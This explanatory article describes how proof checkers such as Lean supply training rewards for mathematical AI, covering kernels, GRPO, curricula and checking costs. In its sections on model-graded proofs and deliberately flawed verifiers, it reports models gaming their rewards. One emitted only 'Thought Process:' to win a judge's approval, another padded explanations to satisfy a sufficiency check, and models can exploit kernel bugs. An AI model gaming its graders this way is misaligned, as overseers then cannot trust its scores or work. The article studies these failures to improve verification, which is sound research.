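# Formal proof checkers as automated feedback for self-improving mathematical AI

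## What a proof checker does and why it might train an AI without limit

A proof assistant is a computer program that checks mathematical statements and proofs written in a formal language by people and, now, AI systems. Most mathematicians who use one use Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft; others include Isabelle, HOL Light and Rocq (formerly Coq). A journal proof leaves out most of its steps and relies on the reader to supply them, whereas a formal proof includes every step. The mathematician Thomas Hales's formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on sphere packing took about 20 work-years. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, a guest post on Terence Tao's blog, Hales (2026) defines a formal proof as one that has passed an exhaustive check, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean users don't have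 to start from those foundations each time, because they can cite standard results, such as a well-known inequality, from Mathlib, a shared, human-reviewed library of definitions and proved theorems.

Proof checkers such as Lean accept or reject a proof without a human judge, so AI researchers also use the verdicts as scores in training. If neither the problems nor the verdicts run out, a system might keep improving through practice alone.

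### From statement to checked proof

In Lean, a theorem's claim, or formal statement, comes first, and its proof follows the sign `:=`. Lean treats the statement as a type, in the programmer's sense of a category such as "whole number" or "piece of text", and the proof as an object of that type. *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, Lean's official textbook, explains that checking whether an object t proves a statement p means checking that t has type p. Compilers for ordinary programming languages routinely do similar checks.

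People rarely write these objects, called proof terms, by hand. They write tactics, commands that transform the current goal into simpler goals or close it, and Lean builds the term from them. Here is a complete proof that "p and q" implies "q and p":

```lean
theorem swap (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p := by
  intro h
  obtain ⟨hp, hq⟩ := h
  exact ⟨hq, hp⟩
```

The top line is the statement. `Prop` makes p and q stand for arbitrary propositions, `∧` means "and", the arrow means "implies", and `by` introduces the tactics. After each tactic, Lean displays what is known and what remains to prove.

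| After this line | Known | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| the statement | nothing yet | p ∧ q → q ∧ p |
| `intro h` | h : p ∧ q | q ∧ p |
| `obtain ⟨hp, hq⟩ := h` | hp : p and hq : q | q ∧ p |
| `exact ⟨hq, hp⟩` | | none left |

The first tactic assumes the left side of the implication and names the assumption h. The second splits h into its two halves. The third combines the halves in the opposite order, which proves the goal. If the last line were `exact ⟨hp, hq⟩`, Lean would report a type mismatch, because that pair proves "p and q" and the goal is "q and p". A tactic can also split one goal into several. If the last line were `constructor`, Lean would replace the goal "q and p" with two goals, q and p, each needing its own proof. Longer proofs branch into trees this way.

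The kernel, a small core program that checks only the proof term, makes the final decision. One term that proves the swap is `fun h => And.intro (And.right h) (And.left h)`, a function that turns any proof of "p and q" into a proof of "q and p". The kernel works from the inside out. Since h has type "p and q", `And.right h` has type q and `And.left h` has type p. `And.intro` joins a proof of q and a proof of p into a proof of "q and p". The whole term therefore has the type required by the statement, and the kernel accepts it.

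Code outside the kernel does not have to be reliable. According to *The Lean Language Reference*, the kernel only checks proof terms, so a bug in a tactic cannot make a false theorem pass. The guide *Type Checking in Lean 4* classes tactics as untrusted code for the same reason. Likewise, nobody has to trust or understand a neural network that writes tactics to trust a proof it produces. However, Lean accepts the placeholder `sorry`, which closes any goal without proving it, and only gives a warning, so anyone using Lean as a judge has to reject proofs that contain it.

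### Checking is easy, finding is hard

The kernel checked the swap with a few comparisons, each on one small piece of the term. Large proofs need many more, sometimes millions, but none of the comparisons requires ingenuity.

Finding a proof is usually harder than checking one. An example is Euclid's theorem that for every number n there is a larger prime. A proof on Lean's home page considers a prime factor of n! + 1, where n! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n. Any prime up to n divides n!, so if it also divided n! + 1 it would have to divide 1, which no prime does. The factor must therefore be larger than n. Once the prover has supplied n! + 1, Lean's automated tactics can do most of the rest. But factorials do not appear in the theorem, so the prover has to come up with n! + 1 itself, out of infinitely many expressions it could try.

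*Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (Polu, Han and colleagues, 2022), a paper from OpenAI, lists the infinite number of possible tactics as the first of two main obstacles. A prover must choose among them at each step, and some contain mathematical terms that it has to invent, whereas a Go player has at most a few hundred legal moves. Even with only ten sensible tactics at each step, a twenty-step proof is one of 10²⁰ possible paths. Failure is also hard to interpret. After a million rejected attempts, the statement may be false, impossible to prove from the axioms, or provable with one more good idea, and no program can tell these cases apart in general.

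This imbalance helps training because a model may produce thousands of bad attempts for each good one, and the kernel will still pick out the good one with little computation.

### The argument, premise by premise

Reinforcement learning is training in which a model makes attempts, each attempt receives a score, called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. The score is usually the hard part. A new drug needs a laboratory test, and a proof in ordinary prose needs an expert, who may take months and may still disagree with colleagues. With Lean as the judge, the argument for unlimited training runs as follows:

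1. Verdicts are cheap.
2. Verdicts are reliable.
3. Problems can be produced without end.
4. A model can learn from verdicts alone.
5. What it learns is mathematics worth having.

Christian Szegedy, then at Google, made an early and very ambitious version of this argument. In *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he argued that machines have the best chance of surpassing humans in general reasoning by "creating a super-human mathematician first", through a system capable of open-ended self-improvement. He expected this within a decade, and was still making the case in a later TWIML AI interview, *Autoformalization and Verifiable Superintelligence with Christian Szegedy*, which presents verifiable data as the means to train models that surpass human scientists in specialized fields. Polu and colleagues wrote more cautiously that continuous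 self-improvement in formal mathematics could "potentially be reduced" to generating suitable sets of statements. In the position paper *Formal Mathematical Reasoning*, Yang, Poesia and colleagues (2024) base their case on two problems that they say automatic feedback eases: advanced mathematics offers little training text, and language models produce plausible reasoning that nobody can easily verify.

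If the argument holds, one branch of AI could progress using computers alone. Thousands of attempts could run in parallel without waiting for experiments or patient follow-up, so the pace would depend mainly on computing power. Szegedy extends the conclusion well beyond mathematics, because reasoning about a physical model or a computer program is also mathematical once someone has stated the premises formally. A checker can confirm what follows from the premises of a cell model, but finding out whether cells behave like the model still takes a laboratory.

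The premise that checking a proof takes little compute is the easiest to accept. The company Harmonic, which built a Lean-based prover, describes Lean as a "reliable and fast reward signal" in The Harmonic Team's *Aristotle* (2025). But fast checking doesn't reduce the compute the model needs to write proofs, including those the kernel rejects. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that training AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for proving theorems in Lean, is beyond the reach of most academic groups. Compute still limits training, so "without limit" here can only mean without a limit set by human graders.

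A proof checker's reliability depends on its kernel, a program that can contain mistakes, as the discussion *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576* illustrates. The checker's result also applies only to the formal statement, which may differ from what its author meant. Even so, few other fields have such a strict check.

An endless supply of problems is useful for training only if the problems are near the edge of what the model can do. A short program can print 1 + 1 = 2, 1 + 2 = 3 and so on forever, but a model will learn almost nothing from the list. Polu and colleagues found that a collection of statements without proofs was enough, provided the difficulty varied enough. Their model solved the easier ones, trained on its own proofs, and moved on to harder ones. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, model theorems as points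 in a network and pair a prover with a conjecturer, a second model that proposes new theorems. In their model, if the network is well connected, a conjecturer that follows a reversible random walk (one that is statistically the same forwards and backwards) is enough to make the number of proved theorems grow exponentially. However, it is an assumption that mathematics is well connected in this way, and the number of theorems can grow without the theorems getting deeper.

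In small domains, a model can learn from a proof checker's verdicts alone. *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) presents Minimo, an agent that starts with only a randomly initialized network and the axioms of a subject. It invents conjectures and tries to prove them. When a search fails, Minimo treats what the search did establish as if it had been the goal, which recovers hundreds of true statements and their proofs from failed attempts. It improved in all three subjects tested, which were propositional logic, the arithmetic of natural numbers, and group theory. Provers aimed at competition problems have started from human writing. Polu and colleagues, for instance, trained their model first on web pages and mathematical text and then on proofs from Mathlib. For such systems, the verdicts add to what the model has learned from human writing, and how far the systems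 could go without that writing is an open question.

The remaining premise, that what the model learns is worth learning, is the weakest, because the checker supplies no information about it. Lean's kernel treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal, so once a proof exists, in the words of Lean's textbook, "it doesn't matter what the proof is". The checker accepts a proof that opens up a subject and one that works through ten thousand cases alike, and it doesn't distinguish a deep theorem from a pointless one. Szegedy wrote in 2019 that no one knew how to steer a search automatically towards interesting theorems, and he proposed having the machine read human mathematics and take its problems from there. Six years later, Hubert and colleagues still list mathematical taste as an open research question. In response to Szegedy's forecast, *What is "human-level mathematical reasoning"?*,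 from the critical newsletter siliconreckoner, asks whether there is exactly one "human level" to reach.

### How far the comparison with AlphaZero holds

Much of the confidence in the argument comes from AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. AlphaZero began with the rules of Go and no human games. It played against itself, using a neural network to suggest moves and judge positions and a search to look ahead, and it trained the network further on the outcomes. The same algorithm mastered chess and shogi. Szegedy says it rediscovered within days what had taken human players centuries. Formal mathematics also has exact rules and an automatic way to recognize success, and *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems*, Google DeepMind's 2024 announcement of AlphaProof, describes a system that couples a language model to AlphaZero's learning algorithm.

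In Go, however, a program can play against a copy of itself, so its opponent is always at the right level and nearly every game produces a winner and a loser to learn from. A prover works from a list of statements. If they are all too hard, it proves none of them and learns almost nothing, and Polu and colleagues observe that it has no obvious way to produce easier ones to practise on first. Go also starts from a single position, from which self-play can reach everything that matters. Mathematics has no such position, as Hubert and colleagues note, so AlphaProof needed a huge and varied supply of problems from outside. Szegedy, an advocate of the analogy, points out that all Go players need roughly the same knowledge, while mathematics consists of loosely connected disciplines, and says that mastering the reasoning in all of them "might be much harder, if not impossible".

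Go also has one fixed goal, which is to win. The rules of logic define a valid proof but not which theorems are worth proving. A conjecturer like Minimo's can replace the missing opponent, since it can learn from the difficulty of past problems what to propose next, but it cannot replace the missing goal. In practice, conjecturers drift towards theorems that are artificially complicated and not fundamental to anything, and Chen and Li designed their improved conjecturer in response. Lean does not penalize contrived theorems, whereas a Go program that drifts into contrived positions soon loses to one that does not.

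### Reward, feedback and certificate

An AI system can use Lean in several ways, which support different conclusions. When Lean's verdict is used as a reward, training strengthens whatever in the model led to accepted proofs, and the change remains when the model is later used without Lean. When Lean gives feedback during an attempt, the feedback changes the draft proof but not the model. Error messages matter more than the verdict here, since they show which step failed and what is still unproved. *Goedel-Prover-V2* (2025), a series of open-source provers, uses messages from Lean's compiler to revise proofs repeatedly.

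A certificate lets other people accept a result even if they know nothing about the proof's origin or have reason to distrust it, so it requires more care. For high-risk cases, including "unaligned AI", *The Lean Language Reference* recommends writing the theorem statement separately in a trusted environment and passing it, together with the proof, to a tool called Comparator. Comparator builds the proof in isolation and then checks it again.

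*Aristotle* does all of this in one system. It learns from proofs that its search has found, and it sends Lean's error messages back to the model so that the model can correct its intermediate statements. A problem counts as solved only when there is a complete Lean proof. *Aristotle* solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad by that standard.

The distinction between certifying a proof and training a model matters most for the headline results of 2026. Hales reports that in September Anthropic announced a formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines of Lean produced in 11 days, and that OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes result, on fluid equations breaking down under an outside force, with a Lean proof attached. Both results show that the checker can certify proofs too long for any referee to read. Neither shows how the models acquired their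 skill, because Lean's kernel would accept the same proof from a model that had never trained on its verdicts. To show that training on verdicts improves a model, researchers have to compare its performance before and after that training on problems it has not seen.

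## How a checker's verdict becomes a training signal

Lean's verdict on a proof is one bit, accept or reject. A prover is a neural network with billions of adjustable parameters, and training has to turn that bit into a small change in each of them. Polu and colleagues used the simplest method, expert iteration, which keeps the accepted proofs, retrains the model on them, and repeats. This discards the rejected attempts, which are nearly all of the attempts on hard problems. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) learns from both accepted and rejected attempts. The Chinese company DeepSeek developed it for mathematical reasoning, and its model DeepSeek-R1 made it popular, as Gupta and Joshi (2026) describe in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards.

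### One step of training

With Lean as the judge, a step of GRPO goes like this:

1. The model reads a formal statement and writes a group of proofs, say eight. It picks each token (a word, a symbol or a fragment of one) at random from probabilities that it computes, so the eight proofs differ.
2. Lean checks each proof.
3. An accepted proof earns a reward of 1 and a rejected proof earns 0.
4. The training program compares each reward with the rest of the group. The result is the attempt's advantage.
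5. The program changes the parameters so that attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and attempts with a negative advantage become less likely.

The advantage of attempt i, with reward rᵢ, is:

```
Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)
```

Suppose Lean accepts one proof of the eight. The mean reward is 1/8, or 0.125, and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), about 0.331. The accepted proof gets an advantage of (1 − 0.125) / 0.331, about +2.65. Each rejected proof gets (0 − 0.125) / 0.331, about −0.38. The eight advantages add up to zero, so the accepted proof's advantage is as large in magnitude as those of the seven rejected proofs combined.

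| Accepted out of 8 | Advantage of an accepted proof | Advantage of a rejected proof |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | |

A success changes the model much more on a problem it rarely solves than on one it nearly always solves. When all eight rewards are equal, the formula would divide zero by zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator, which makes every advantage zero.

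The probability of a whole proof is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the update makes a proof more likely by raising the probability of each token in it, with a push proportional to the advantage. Because eight attempts provide little evidence, most versions limit how far one update can go. In *Leanabell-Prover-V2*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained two small provers with a variant of GRPO that stops raising a token's probability once it reaches 1.28 times the old value, and stops lowering it at 0.8 times. Many versions also penalize the model for drifting from a frozen copy of itself.

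Seemingly minor details can determine whether training works at all. Ji and colleagues initially averaged over the tokens within each attempt and then over attempts, as GRPO originally did. This gives a token in a long attempt less weight than a token in a short one, and their training collapsed. It became stable when they gave every token equal weight.

However, every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, whether or not it affected the outcome. For example, an attempt to prove the previous section's theorem, that "p and q" implies "q and p", might begin correctly with `intro h` and `obtain ⟨hp, hq⟩ := h` but end with `exact ⟨hp, hq⟩`, which has the pair in the wrong order. Lean rejects the proof, and the update makes all three tactics less likely, including the two good ones. Accepted attempts make the good tactics more likely again, so the error tends to average out over many groups,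 but this takes a lot of averaging when a long proof has one bad step near the end.

### Groups that teach nothing

If Lean rejects all eight attempts, the model gets no training signal from them, however close one came. This problem, called sparse reward, is severe for hard theorems. If a model proves a statement once in 1,000 tries, the chance that eight attempts include a success is 1 − 0.999⁸, or about 0.8%. With 32 attempts it is about 3%, and reaching an even chance takes 693 attempts. According to Ji and colleagues, training rarely uses more than 8 to 32 attempts per problem, because more would take too much computation. Training on a problem this hard will therefore almost always use computing time without changing the model.

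Problems that the model always solves are as useless for training as those it never solves. Ji and colleagues drop any group of attempts that all get the same verdict, and train only on statements that the model proves between one time in eight and one time in two. Stronger models leave fewer such statements, and the results suggest that this limits how much they improve. On MiniF2F, a benchmark of olympiad-style problems stated formally, ordinary training on verdicts raised a 7-billion-parameter prover, a small version of Kimina-Prover, from 63.1% to 65.5% of problems solved within 32 attempts. The same training left a stronger prover of the same size, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, at 75.6%.

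The paper's own method did better, reaching 68.4% with the Kimina model and 76.6% with the DeepSeek model, but most of the gain came from letting the models send a draft to Lean, read the error messages and revise. The Kimina model's first drafts alone solved 64.7%, 1.6 points more than before training, and revision added the other 3.7 points. The DeepSeek model's first drafts solved 75.4%, no better than before training, so its whole gain came from revision. Training may well have taught the models to revise, but it did little for their ability to write a correct proof unaided.

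### Credit for individual tactics

A training program can also use Lean's error messages, which show where a proof failed, to reward parts of it. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, split each proof into its tactics and score them separately:

- Every tactic in an accepted proof scores 1.
- In a rejected proof, each tactic before the first error scores −0.05.
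- The tactic with the first error, and everything after it, scores −0.1.

Later tactics are also penalized because the model wrote them as the continuation of a proof that was already broken. The program subtracts the group's success rate from each score and adds the result to the ordinary advantage, but only at the first token of the tactic. That token is usually the tactic's name, such as `intro` or `exact`, which largely determines the kind of step that follows.

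In a group with one success in eight, the scheme gives `intro` and `obtain` in the proof with the swapped pair −0.05 − 0.125, or −0.175, and gives `exact` −0.225. Added to the ordinary −0.38, these come to about −0.55 and −0.60, so the good tactics in a bad proof are still penalized almost as much as the faulty one. The opening tokens of tactics in the accepted proof get about +3.52. The scheme also produces some signal where plain GRPO has none. If all eight attempts fail, the ordinary advantages are zero but the tactic scores remain, and the faulty tactics get twice the penalty of the sound ones. This can steer the model away from errors but can't show it a step that would have worked, because no attempt contained a complete proof.

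A tactic can also be valid but useless. Lean will accept a step that proves 1 + 1 = 2 in the middle of a proof about primes. Rewarding every valid step would encourage the model to write such filler, and the small negative scores avoid this in rejected proofs. Filler in accepted proofs would still earn a reward, but Kim and Yun found that average proof length stayed stable.

Training on verdicts and tactic scores together was tested on two 7-billion-parameter provers, using 10,000 examples from a collection of 3.26 million proofs. The clearest gain was for STP-Lean on the MiniF2F benchmark. With 64 attempts per problem, it solved 56.7% before the new training, 57.9% after training on verdicts alone, and 59.2% after training on both. With 32 attempts, verdicts alone did not help: it solved 55.9% before and 55.7% after, compared with 57.1% after training on both.

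The other differences are hard to distinguish from noise. On ProofNet, which takes its problems from undergraduate textbooks, STP-Lean stayed at about 19% with 64 attempts in every setup that included verdicts, with or without tactic scores. The ProofNet test set has 186 problems, so one problem changes the score by about half a percentage point. The other model, based on DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, went from 57.2% to 57.8% on MiniF2F with 64 attempts, and tactic scores alone did equally well. STP-Lean's 59.2% also fell to 57.8% when Kim and Yun spread the credit over all the tokens of a tactic instead of giving it to the first. Unlike most current provers, their models write Lean code without reasoning first, and Kim and Yun leave open how to score steps in a long chain of reasoning.

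Ji and colleagues tried finer rewards of another sort. They left failures alone and added a bonus to accepted proofs, so that some successes counted for more than others. They tested three bonuses on the Kimina model, one at a time:

| Reward | MiniF2F, 32 attempts |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 63.1% |
| Success or failure only | 68.4% |
| Plus a bonus based on the number of tactics | 69.2% |
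| Plus a bonus for powerful automated tactics | 68.0% |
| Plus a bonus for tactics that close many goals at once | 67.2% |

Two of the three did worse than a plain success-or-failure reward, and the third gained 0.8 points. That gain is hard to interpret because the paper describes shorter proofs as better, but its printed formula adds the number of tactics to the reward, which would favour longer proofs. Ji and colleagues kept the plain reward for their main experiments.

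The two studies are compatible because Kim and Yun's scores locate the error in a failed proof, while the Leanabell bonuses reward some correct proofs more than others. The bonuses rest on a guess, unsupported by Lean, about what makes a good proof. Error locations come from Lean itself and are the more promising addition, though so far they have improved results by only a couple of points on small models.

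### Exact verdicts and model-graded proofs

Lean can only check formal proofs, but mathematicians write nearly all of theirs in prose. For DeepSeekMath-V2, released in 2025, DeepSeek trained a language model to grade informal proofs and used the grades as the reward for a model that writes them. Such a grader needs no translation into Lean and no library of formal definitions, so it can work in any branch of mathematics. It can also give partial credit for a proof with a small gap. But the grader is also a neural network and makes mistakes, so the prover is trained on some incorrect grades.

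Gupta and Joshi collect measurements of such errors, mostly from the simpler task of judging final answers. On MATH-500, a set of competition questions, a language model used as a judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. A program that compared answers by fixed rules accepted no wrong answers but rejected 10.4% of correct ones. Such programs typically make this kind of error because they fail to recognize correct answers in an unexpected format. Grading full proofs is harder than judging final answers, because an error can be in any line and there is no answer key.

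How much harm such errors do depends on whether the model can learn to cause them. Suppose a grader errs at random, accepting a share a of wrong answers and rejecting a share b of correct ones. A correct answer then receives an average reward of 1 − b, and a wrong one receives a. GRPO subtracts the group mean, so only the difference between them, 1 − a − b, matters. For the MATH-500 judge, this is about 0.5. If its errors were random, the model would learn about half as fast, but in the right direction. Experiments with random errors roughly support this. In one that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, so this tolerance isn't reliable.

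Grading errors do far more damage when a specific feature of the answer triggers them. In a test on arithmetic problems, a grader that wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python" reduced the model's real success rate to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a grader without this flaw. Language models used as judges have such triggers even when nobody plants them. One judge tended to approve responses that opened like a piece of reasoning, and a model trained against it ended up writing only "Thought Process:" in 94% of its outputs. Against another judge, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers. Adding more judges has limited benefit because they make the same mistakes. Nine leading models together provided about as much information as two independent votes. A judge may also catch fewer errors as the model it grades improves. In one study, the share of wrong answers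 that a judge caught fell from 68% to 17% as the model producing them got stronger.

A confident opening doesn't make Lean's kernel more likely to accept a proof. The kernel does have bugs that a model can learn to exploit, but people can find and fix them one by one. In training, Lean also regularly rejects a few correct proofs, because researchers stop any check that runs too long and count the proof as a failure. Kim and Yun compared limits of 5, 10, 15 and 30 seconds. Five seconds gave the worst results, since it cut off even fairly simple proofs. Fifteen seconds was best overall, and limits of 10 to 15 seconds sometimes beat 30, perhaps because they push the model towards shorter proofs. So in practice the model is rewarded for proofs that Lean can check quickly, which is close to the intended reward but not the same.

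### Training against deliberately bad verifiers

Researchers seldom know how far a grader's scores are from the truth, which makes the grader's effect on training hard to measure. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, November 2026) avoids this problem by using a task where a computer can work out the truth exactly. The model had to explain decisions made by access rules, such as those that allow or block an AI agent's use of a tool, rather than prove theorems. Each situation had ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and the target domain, and there were 124,416 possible situations. A program could list every minimal set of features that forced a given decision, and so could score an explanation by whether it cited the features that mattered and left out the rest.

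Arunkumar and colleagues then made seven flawed versions of this exact verifier and trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each for 150 steps. They also scored the model with the exact verifier throughout, without using those scores for training. Before training, the model scored 0.731 on rules it had not seen. Where the table gives two scores, they come from two runs with different random seeds.

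| Verifier used in training | Its flaw | True score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | none | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Outcome only | checks the decision and ignores the reasons | 0.714 |
| Sufficiency | asks only whether the cited features are enough | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | has no penalty for irrelevant features | 0.692 |
| Random noise, 5% | misreads 5% of features | 0.821 |
| Random noise, 15% | misreads 15% of features | 0.678, 0.648 |
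| Random noise, 30% | misreads 30% of features | 0.641 |
| Coarse categories | confuses related features | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outdated rules | is missing one rule | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language model as judge | a model picks out the cited features | 0.865 |

The sufficiency verifier shows how a flawed reward can rise while the work gets worse. Citing every feature guarantees that the cited features are sufficient, so the model learned to cite unnecessary ones. In one of the two runs, the average number of cited features rose from 5.1 to 8.6 out of ten. By the end, the verifier's scores were near-perfect, but the true score had fallen below its starting point.

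The outcome-only verifier failed as the GRPO formula predicts. The model almost always got the decision right, so every attempt in a group usually earned 1 and all the advantages were zero. The model received no signal in 137 of the 150 steps. This result should carry over to Lean because it depends on equal rewards, not on the subject. The neglect of reasons carries over less well, since Lean checks the reasoning in a formal proof.

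Verifiers that got the scores wrong but the ranking mostly right did little harm, which makes sense because GRPO only compares attempts within a group. Before any training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each verifier preferred the worse of two explanations. The outcome-only verifier did so 50% of the time, no better than chance, compared with 21% for sufficiency and 3% for coarse categories. For the same amount of misranking, verifiers that scored too generously did about 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored too harshly. If the same holds in mathematics, a time limit that rejects some valid proofs is a much smaller worry than a bug that accepts invalid ones.

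The sizes of these effects are uncertain. When the team repeated the experiment with other software, hardware and models, the sufficiency verifier did harm in all ten runs, but the loss was between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with about 0.22 originally, and none of the explanations they tested accounts for the gap. The language model's good result as a judge is also little evidence that it could grade proofs well, because it only had to pick out which features an explanation mentioned, which is much easier than finding a mistake in an argument.

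### What checking costs

A checker that must score every attempt has to be fast. The most detailed timings come from Eureka, a public service that completes Lean proofs (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2026, *EUREKA*). In 2,044 runs with a single AI agent, all on problems that Eureka eventually solved, waiting for the language model took 85.8% of the time and calls to Lean took 8.8%. Lean's share was low partly because Eureka keeps Mathlib loaded in memory between checks. The share varies with the work, and in one long search, helper agents spent 31% to 49% of their time in Lean.

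These figures are for finding proofs with a finished model. Training also takes time to update the parameters, which would make Lean's share smaller. But a model that writes short proofs without reasoning first, like Kim and Yun's, takes little time to generate them, which would make Lean's share larger. The checks are independent, so they can run in parallel on ordinary processors. If 24 attempts all hit a 15-second limit, checking them would occupy one processor for six minutes, or 24 processors for 15 seconds. Scoring individual tactics adds almost nothing to the checking time, because Lean has already produced the necessary information.

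Even a whole library is manageable to check. The Lean Kernel Arena, a website that compares about three dozen programs for checking Lean proofs, uses all of Mathlib as its largest test. The exported definitions and proofs fill 5.9 gigabytes and 112 million lines. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"*, the official kernel checks them in 33.7 minutes using 9.9 gigabytes of memory, and the fastest checker, nano-lean, takes 63 seconds. The arena calculates these times from the number of processor instructions, at a fixed six billion per second, so that results from different machines are comparable.

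The time needed to check a proof depends on how much computation the kernel must do, and the proof's length is a poor guide to that. One of the arena's stress tests is 111 kilobytes and takes the official kernel 14 seconds, while a 3.6-megabyte file from Lean's own core library takes 0.38 seconds. The Mathlib test also excludes compilation, in which Lean runs the tactics to build the proof terms.

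Compiling became a serious obstacle with the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Anthropic's model Claude wrote the proof largely on its own, and it was the first complete one to pass a computer check. The version the company checked in August 2026 contains 29,511 theorems, by the count in Anthropic's technical report, and about 533,000 smaller lemmas inside the proof files. It has 13 million lines, or about 10.5 million without automatically generated boilerplate. The full proof is more than five times the size of Mathlib, according to DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University group whose members helped build Prove2Me, the platform Claude used.

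Prove2Me arranges a project as a tree of statements linked by Lean proofs and tracks which theorems depend on which. Checking a proof in Lean requires the statements of the theorems it cites but not their proofs, so many agents can work in parallel, each on its own part of the tree. They finished more than 100 theorems an hour on average over the 11-day run.

The proof used known mathematics. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who had been leading a human effort to formalize the theorem, explains in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that Claude followed a 1995 exposition of Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor's original proof, while his own project follows a more modern route. The theorem was the last one left to formalize on a list of 100 that people in the field had used as a benchmark for 20 years.

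Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine the code. As he recounts in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), he tried to compile it in a sandbox, since AI-written code could in theory delete his files, but his computer quickly ran out of memory. He told the company that he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled on it.

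## Where the practice problems come from

Lean can check proofs, but it doesn't supply theorems to prove. A model that practises on its own therefore needs a stock of formal statements, many of them near the limit of its ability.

Human-written statements are the obvious first source. Polu and colleagues used about 25,000 theorems from Mathlib. All had human proofs, but the model searched for its own and trained on those it found. Between the first round and the ninth, the number of theorems it had proved rose from 17,390 to 19,476. Mathlib is less useful for competition preparation because it consists mainly of general theorems and lemmas, with very few exercises. The team therefore formalized 327 exercises by hand, mostly from two textbooks for school students who enter mathematics contests. The model eventually proved 100 of them, which the team took as a sign that the collection was too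 sparse.

### Learning from graded problems

Polu and colleagues wrote a program that generates inequalities to test whether a model can work its way up a curriculum, a set of problems that leads from easy to hard, without being shown their solutions. The program builds them from six well-known inequalities, such as the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. One setting, from 0 to 6, controls how deeply it nests these, and another, from 0 to 7, controls how complicated the expressions inside them are. The team generated 100 statements without proofs for each of the 56 combinations of settings, or 5,600 statements. To get the model started, they also gave it 100 easy inequalities with proofs.

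They then compared two procedures on the same statements. One retrained the model on its own proofs after every round, and the other kept searching with the original model. Of the 800 statements at the deepest level of nesting, the retrained model proved six and the original model proved none. Six is a small number, but nobody had shown the model a proof at that depth, so it had learned from easier proofs how to find these.

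Some of this carried over to other problems. With 64 attempts per problem on the MiniF2F test set, the model solved 33.6% before these rounds of training, 35.2% after training on Mathlib theorems, and 36.6% when the training also included the inequalities and the textbook exercises. The generator can keep producing problems indefinitely, but all of them are combinations of the same six inequalities.

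### Translating problems in bulk

People have written far more mathematics problems in ordinary language than in Lean. Xin, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeek-Prover*, turned a large collection of them into training data for a 7-billion-parameter model. Later provers are much stronger, but many still rely on some version of this pipeline:

1. Collect problems. The team took 869,659 from online exercises, exams and competitions, mostly in algebra and number theory.
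2. Translate them into Lean. The model was bad at this at first, so the team trained it on Mathlib statements paired with English descriptions that GPT-4 had written.
3. Filter the translations. This left 712,073 formal statements.
4. Try to prove each statement and, at the same time, its negation.
5. Retrain the model on every proof that Lean accepts, and repeat the whole process with the improved model.

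The filter had two parts. First, the model graded each statement from "excellent" to "poor", and the team dropped the two lowest grades. Then the model looked for statements with contradictory assumptions. One translation, for example, assumed that every complex number z satisfies z² = −1, which gives 1 = −1 when z = 1. Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion from a contradiction, so the model would learn nothing about the intended problem from such a proof. To catch these cases, the model replaced the conclusion with `False` and tried to prove that. If it succeeded, the statement was discarded.

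Even after filtering, at least 20% of the statements were incorrect. A prover that looked only for proofs of the statements would use all its attempts on each incorrect one and find nothing. If the program also searches for a proof of the negation, it can stop as soon as either search succeeds, and a proof of the negation is also good training material. But the negation Xin and colleagues use keeps the assumptions and denies only the conclusion, so some false statements have negations that can't be proved either. For example, if the assumption is that x is positive and the conclusion is that x is greater than 1, neither version has a proof, because the conclusion holds for some positive numbers and fails for others. Both searches then use all their attempts.

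The process eventually produced about 8 million proofs. Over four further rounds of the loop, the model's score on the MiniF2F test set rose from 34.0% to 46.3%, with 128 attempts per problem. Training on translated problems gave a score of 42.6%, compared with 31.2% for training on Mathlib alone, although the translated set contained about 13 times as much text.

More proofs helped less and less, as a separate test with subsets of the data showed:

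| Proofs used in training | MiniF2F, 128 attempts |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 24.2% |
| 10,000 | 32.0% |
| 100,000 | 37.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 38.1% |
| 8,066,621 | 40.2% |

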